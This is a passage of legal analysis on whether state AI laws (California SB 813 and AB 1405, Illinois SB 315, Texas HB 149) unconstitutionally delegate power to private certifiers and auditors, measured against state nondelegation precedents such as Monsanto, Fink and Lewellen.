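The year after *Protz*, a California law that also relied on an outside body's future decisions survived a legal challenge. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". It also bars businesses from releasing those chemicals into drinking water. The state's list must include certain chemicals that the International Agency for Research on Cancer identifies as carcinogens. The agency is based in France and is part of the World Health Organization.

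In 2015 the agency classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". California's own experts had looked at the chemical in 1997 and 2007 and found no evidence that it causes cancer. But the state office that keeps the list said it had to add glyphosate and could not consider arguments about the quality of the agency's evidence. Monsanto and several farm groups sued.

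The challengers lost in the California Court of Appeal's *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018). The court held that the voters had settled the fundamental policy, which was to warn people about carcinogens, and had left the agency only the factual question of which chemicals those were. The state had also argued that relying on findings an outside body makes for its own purposes is not a delegation at all. The court refused to adopt that argument and went on to look for safeguards.

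The court found the main safeguard in the law's exemptions. A business escapes liability if it shows that exposure at the relevant level poses "no significant risk", which the regulations generally set at one extra cancer case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. So a listing does not automatically lead to a penalty. The court also thought that the agency, which had begun its work long before Proposition 65, had good reason to be careful because its funding and influence depend on its scientific reputation.

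This reasoning gives the manufacturer less protection than it may seem to. The business must prove that its product is safe enough, and the chemical stays on the list even if the business succeeds. Monsanto's side argued that the listing caused losses, but the court attributed them to independent decisions by customers and others. The court also treated complaints about the agency's review of glyphosate as irrelevant, because the law's safeguards would limit the effect of any error. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as the Washington Legal Foundation noted in *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018).

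*Monsanto* is an imperfect precedent for private bodies because it involved a cancer agency that governments created and run. The challengers also invoked California's constitutional ban on ballot measures that give a private corporation a function or power, but the court rejected that argument because of the agency's governmental status. The court's analysis of delegation did not depend on that status, but a trade association could not claim it.

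### What separates the two results

The California Court of Appeal distinguished rules from facts when it contrasted Proposition 65 with earlier California cases about building codes. In one of those cases, from 1997, a court refused to read state law as automatically adopting a private plumbing association's future codes. A new code changes what builders must do, whereas a new entry on the cancer list applies an existing duty to one more chemical. The AMA guide is closer to a code by this measure, because each edition changed how every injured worker was rated.

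The distinction between fact-finding and lawmaking is helpful, but a lawyer defending a statute will describe the outside body's work as fact-finding, while the opponent will describe it as lawmaking. One could say that Pennsylvania had settled the policy, lifetime benefits for people with at least 50% impairment, and that the AMA only supplied a way to measure impairment. One could also say that adding glyphosate to the list created new duties for everyone who sold it.

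A stronger difference is how a person could challenge a bad decision. A glyphosate seller could avoid the law's penalties by presenting evidence about the actual risk. Protz could dispute whether her doctor had applied the guide correctly, but not whether the guide was a sound measure of impairment.

The two courts also accept different safeguards. California counts a private body's incentives and reputation, while Wecht looked for hearings, public comments and reasons. The AMA also had a reputation to protect and wrote its guide for use well beyond Pennsylvania, and a California court might well have given those facts more weight. The opposite results therefore come partly from the laws and partly from the states' doctrines, but two cases are not enough to say how much each contributed.

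### New York and Illinois

The clearest case of private control over entry to a trade comes from New York. State law required racehorse owners, trainers and jockeys to get a licence from the Jockey Club, a private corporation. The club refused to license Jule Fink, an owner. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, held that the legislature could not give this licensing power to a private corporation.

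*Fink* is clearer than the disputes over accredited colleges because the Jockey Club judged the applicant directly and its refusal could keep that person out of the sport. The case does not rule out letting a private body test or recommend applicants when an official makes the decision.

Illinois has little law on private delegation, so the state's AI measure, SB 315, has no clear precedent. In the best-known case, *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1914), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that banned large billboards on mostly residential blocks unless the owners of most of the street frontage agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in 1917. Neighbours could only lift a ban that the city had imposed. The decision therefore supports laws that let private consent relax a public rule, but it offers little guidance on private bodies that write standards or judge compliance.

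The Illinois Supreme Court set out a test for delegating power to agencies in *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), a case about a state insurance official's power to write a standard fire policy. The legislature must identify whom it is regulating, what harm it wants to prevent and what means the agency may use. Illinois courts could apply this test to private bodies, or they could follow Texas and apply a stricter one. No modern Illinois Supreme Court decision appears to settle which test applies.

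| State | What the court asks first | What most often defeats a law |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Is the recipient of the power private? If so, the eight factors apply | Weak official review of a body with money at stake |
| California | Did the legislature settle the fundamental policy? | Industry control of the rules without safeguards; for local functions, the express ban |
| Pennsylvania | Did the legislature make the basic policy choices? | No standards or procedures to restrain the recipient |
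| New York | Does a private body hold a government power, such as licensing? | Private control over who gets a licence, as in *Fink* |
| Illinois | Unsettled for private bodies | Too few cases to say |

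## State AI laws measured against these tests

California's SB 813 is a good test case because the original bill would have given private certifiers broad power, and the enacted version removed almost all of it. Comparing the two versions shows which features cause constitutional trouble.

### How SB 813 changed

The version of California's SB 813 that a state Senate committee heard on April 29, 2025 would have required the Attorney General to designate at least one private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" (MRO) to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, each applicant would submit a plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" to prevent injuries and property damage. The Attorney General could not modify the plan. An MRO would certify systems and decertify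 any that did not meet the requirements it had set.

Certification gave developers an affirmative defence. If an MRO had certified a system by the time it hurt someone, the victim could win damages for injury or lost property only by showing intentional misconduct. The defence also covered companies that used the system. The committee's staff imagined a company that bought certified self-driving software, noticed serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

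The Attorney General could revoke an MRO's designation, for example if its plan was misleading or a system it had certified caused significant harm. But each MRO would audit its own independence from the AI industry, and the bill did not explain how the Attorney General would monitor MROs between their applications, which were due every three years. The staff also feared that MROs competing for customers would lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become an MRO itself and thought only a handful of bodies could qualify.

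Three civil-society groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, objected that the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority". They said it gave the Attorney General too little direction on matters such as what counted as "acceptable mitigation of risk". The bill also seemed to require at least one designation even if no applicant was good enough. The California Chamber of Commerce, which usually has different concerns, also complained that "heightened care" had no clear meaning.

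The bill's supporters did not answer the delegation objection directly. State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that standards should come from independent experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". A group of academics and other experts wrote that government agencies struggle to regulate such fast-changing technology, and that the MROs would remain accountable to officials. These are good reasons to let experts design tests, but they leave open who should decide how much risk the public must accept.

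McNerney agreed to several amendments at the hearing. One replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. The presumption would probably have mattered much less than the defence, since someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The amendments would also have required the Attorney General to write minimum requirements for MROs' plans and rules on their conflicts of interest. The bill then stalled in another committee in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

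In January 2026 McNerney revived it in a different form. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions. The new text dropped the presumption, renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and had a new state commission designate them. By June the bill also had the commission write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to do this for every industry. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the state-written standards, a change that BSA, a software trade group, welcomed.

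Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An IVO proposes its own tests and methods. It may charge the companies it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

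If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that amendments in July added this clause. The clause is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed an MRO's standards.

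The clause made more sense when a commission was going to publish standards. Under the final law, the agency only has to identify existing standards while it writes its criteria for IVOs. The law does not specify which of those standards count in court or whether later editions count automatically, but this matters little because no standard can decide a case.

### Both versions under the Texas and California tests

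No court has applied the Lewellen factors to SB 813, and no Texas court would have reason to. The table below is an analysis of each version as if it were a Texas statute.

| Factor | April 2025 version | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government review | Against: the Attorney General could not modify plans, and no official had to approve a certification | In favour: an agency sets the criteria and can end a designation |
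| Representation | Against: people whom AI might injure had no vote or seat | Partly in favour: working groups advise the agency |
| Applying law to individuals | Against: certifying one system could defeat a particular victim's claim | In favour: an assessment binds nobody |
| Conflict of interest | Against: MROs would compete for customers and audit themselves | Mixed: customers pay, but not according to the result |
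| Criminal powers | In favour | In favour |
| Narrowness | Against: the bill covered all AI and most injury claims | Mixed: the law covers all AI but has little legal effect |
| Expertise | In favour: the Attorney General had to consider qualifications | In favour: the agency must do the same |
| Legislative standards | Against: the bill did not define acceptable risk | Mixed: the law guides the choice of IVOs but not their methods |
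| Likely result | Invalid | Valid |

The 2025 version does badly on six factors, including government review and conflict of interest, the two that have best tracked the results in Texas. Its defenders could reply that certification was voluntary and that the legislature could have limited negligence suits without involving an MRO, an argument that resembles Justice Owen's dissent in *FM Properties*. But a pedestrian hit by a certified car had no say in the AI developer's decision to seek certification or its choice of certifier, and so is in much the same position as the landowners' downstream neighbours in that case.

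The amended version of May 2025 would have had a better chance of passing these tests. The Attorney General's rules would have strengthened it on review, conflicts and standards, and an injured person could still have won in court.

A Texas court might not need the eight factors to assess the law California enacted, because Attorney General Paxton's threshold question is whether a law delegates power at all. This one probably doesn't, since an IVO cannot make a rule, apply one or bring one into force.

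Under California's safeguards test, the first issue for the 2025 version is whether the legislature settled the fundamental policy. The central policy question was how safe an AI system must be before people it harms lose their right to sue for negligence, and the bill left most of that to the MRO's plan. A lawyer defending the bill would argue that the legislature had chosen to protect careful developers and left MROs to work out the details. As in *Bayside Timber*, officials could accept or reject the private body's rules but not write their own. But MROs had to be independent of the industry they judged, so a California court might view them more favorably than it viewed the timber owners.

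The safeguards were also weak. The defence depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury, so revoking an MRO's designation afterwards would not have helped the victim. The weedkiller sellers in *Monsanto* could escape liability with evidence of the actual risk, but someone injured by a certified system could have presented strong evidence of carelessness and still lost. The 2025 version would probably have failed in California too, though less clearly than in Texas, because California courts have been fairly lenient since the 1970s.

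The enacted version should pass easily, because a judge or jury weighs the audit along with the other evidence. California's express ban on delegating municipal functions is unlikely to matter for either version, since overseeing AI across the state is not a municipal function.

### Illinois: an audit that ends in a report

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for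 managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year.

The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties and describes any material deviations. The company then publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The auditor's findings neither trigger a penalty nor prevent a lawsuit. If the Attorney General thinks a company skipped its audit or broke its own framework, the state must sue to obtain a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A court, not the auditor, makes the binding decision.

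A company that objected to having to pay a private body to inspect it would have a weaker complaint than the cotton growers had, because the Act lets the company choose its auditor and bars either from having a financial interest in the other.

More unusually, each company writes the framework that the state can punish it for breaking. The Illinois Act leaves all of a company's other legal duties in place. This distinguishes it from *FM Properties*, where landowners' plans displaced city rules, and which could otherwise seem to threaten this arrangement.

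Dynamic incorporation arises in two places. One is the requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which specifies no date or edition. This affects how auditors work but not what developers must do. The larger problem may be that few such standards or practices exist. Four business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

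The other place is a provision that lets a developer comply by meeting federal rules or guidance that the Illinois agency has designated as equivalent. A developer that chooses this route and then falls short of the federal text breaks Illinois law, even if federal officials changed the text after Illinois designated it. This is a kind of delegation problem, but it involves federal officials rather than a private body. It is also mild, because the developer opts in and the agency has to update its guidance if the federal text stops being equivalent.

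### California: a registry of auditors

AB 1405 became law in California on the same day as SB 813. After January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or perform an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law without registering with the Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry after giving notice and a chance to respond. A public body therefore decides who may practise, unlike in New York's *Fink* case, where a private club controlled entry to horseracing.

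The law relies more on private standards than SB 813 does. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's requirements on reports and independence by following the applicable professional standards, including the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private professional body.

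The law does not specify which edition of the AICPA's code applies. If the AICPA loosened its rules on conflicts of interest, California's requirements for accountants who audit AI systems might loosen as well. The agency can adopt extra independence standards for auditors, but it is unclear whether they would bind accountants who use this route. This arrangement somewhat resembles the one in *Protz*, where a private association could change a legal test without any official's approval.

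But AB 1405 has more safeguards. Accountants must also follow the state's accountancy statute and regulations, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The AICPA writes its code for the whole profession, so it has little reason to change it for AI audits in one state. A court could also avoid the problem by reading the law as adopting the code as it stood in 2026, much as in California's 1997 plumbing code case.

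### Texas: a defence that follows a framework

HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, is the only one of these laws that a Texas court would judge. Among other things, it forbids developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. The Attorney General enforces it, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

Under the law, a company "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Compliance alone is not enough. The framework can be the "most recent version" of a guide to generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

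The court makes the binding decision on whether the framework is recognised and whether the company followed it. But the law still involves dynamic incorporation, because NIST can change what a Texas company must do to qualify without any Texas official's approval. The Lewellen factors would not apply to NIST, which is a public body, but they could apply to a private body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) if its framework qualified.

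Such a private body would do badly on the government review factor, and companies that help write its standards might have an interest in easy ones. Other factors would favour it, because it would not apply the law to particular companies and would be writing for users around the world rather than to govern Texans. The *Lewellen* majority recognised that this kind of independent purpose helps a law survive. The defence also covers only violations that a company finds itself, so a Texas court would probably uphold it.

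A Texas cybersecurity law uses the same technique. It recognises programmes that follow the current versions of standards from ISO and the Center for Internet Security, a private non-profit. A ruling against HB 149 on this ground would also put that law in doubt, which would support Justice Cornyn's worry in *Lewellen* about how many statutes the test might reach.

### Is certifying only fact-finding?

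The best general defence of a liability shield is that the certifier finds facts and the legislature decides what follows from them. The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Taylor v. Gate Pharmaceuticals* (2003) supports this argument. A Michigan law protected drug makers from most product liability suits if the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and its label. People who had taken diet drugs argued that the law gave a federal agency the power to decide what counted as reasonable care in Michigan.

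The court upheld the law. It reasoned that the legislature itself had decided that a maker with FDA approval had been careful enough. The approval had significance of its own because it existed for reasons unrelated to Michigan's injury law. The legislature voted to repeal this protection in 2023, but that was a policy choice and did not undo the court's reasoning.

A private AI certifier is a harder case than the FDA. The FDA is a public agency that applies a standard Congress wrote, and courts can review its decisions. An MRO would have been a private body applying requirements from its own plan. The FDA would approve drugs even if Michigan had no shield, while the MROs of 2025 would have existed mainly to give certificates under SB 813. This makes it harder to describe their certificates as outside facts that the legislature merely noticed.

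Money is another, less clear-cut difference. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, so payment alone cannot be disqualifying. But a company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its drug to another agency instead, whereas a developer could have approached a second MRO.

The word "fact" also covers two separate judgments. Suppose a certifier tests whether a chatbot refuses to help users make a weapon, and it refuses 97 times out of 100. The score is a fact that another tester could check, but whether 97 is good enough to take away an injured person's claim is a policy question. The 2025 version of SB 813 let the MRO decide both, subject to the Attorney General's initial approval of its plan. A legislature that wanted to rely on *Taylor* would be safer if it, or an agency, set the passing score and left only the testing to the certifier.

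The same distinction helps explain why Illinois's audits are legally safer. An auditor must make some judgment about the law to decide whether a company "substantially complied," but the Attorney General and a court can make that judgment again for themselves.

### Courts and Congress so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a state AI law gives too much power to a private body, probably because most of the relevant provisions have not begun to operate. Illinois's audits start in 2028. California has until 2028 to finish its IVO criteria and until 2029 to open its auditor registry.

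HB 149 is already in force, but a test case may be slow to emerge. Companies that use its defence have no reason to challenge it. The state is the party that loses from the defence, but to challenge it, the Attorney General would have to argue that part of a Texas statute is unconstitutional.

Congress does not appear to have displaced these laws either, although it has considered doing so. The Texas governor noted in the 2025 signing message for HB 149 that a federal budget bill would bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July 2025.

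In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year to check their compliance. The centre would review the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General. If Congress passed something like this, the federal rule that a private body must stay subordinate to an agency would govern those IVOs. The state tests would still apply to any state AI laws that Congress left in place.
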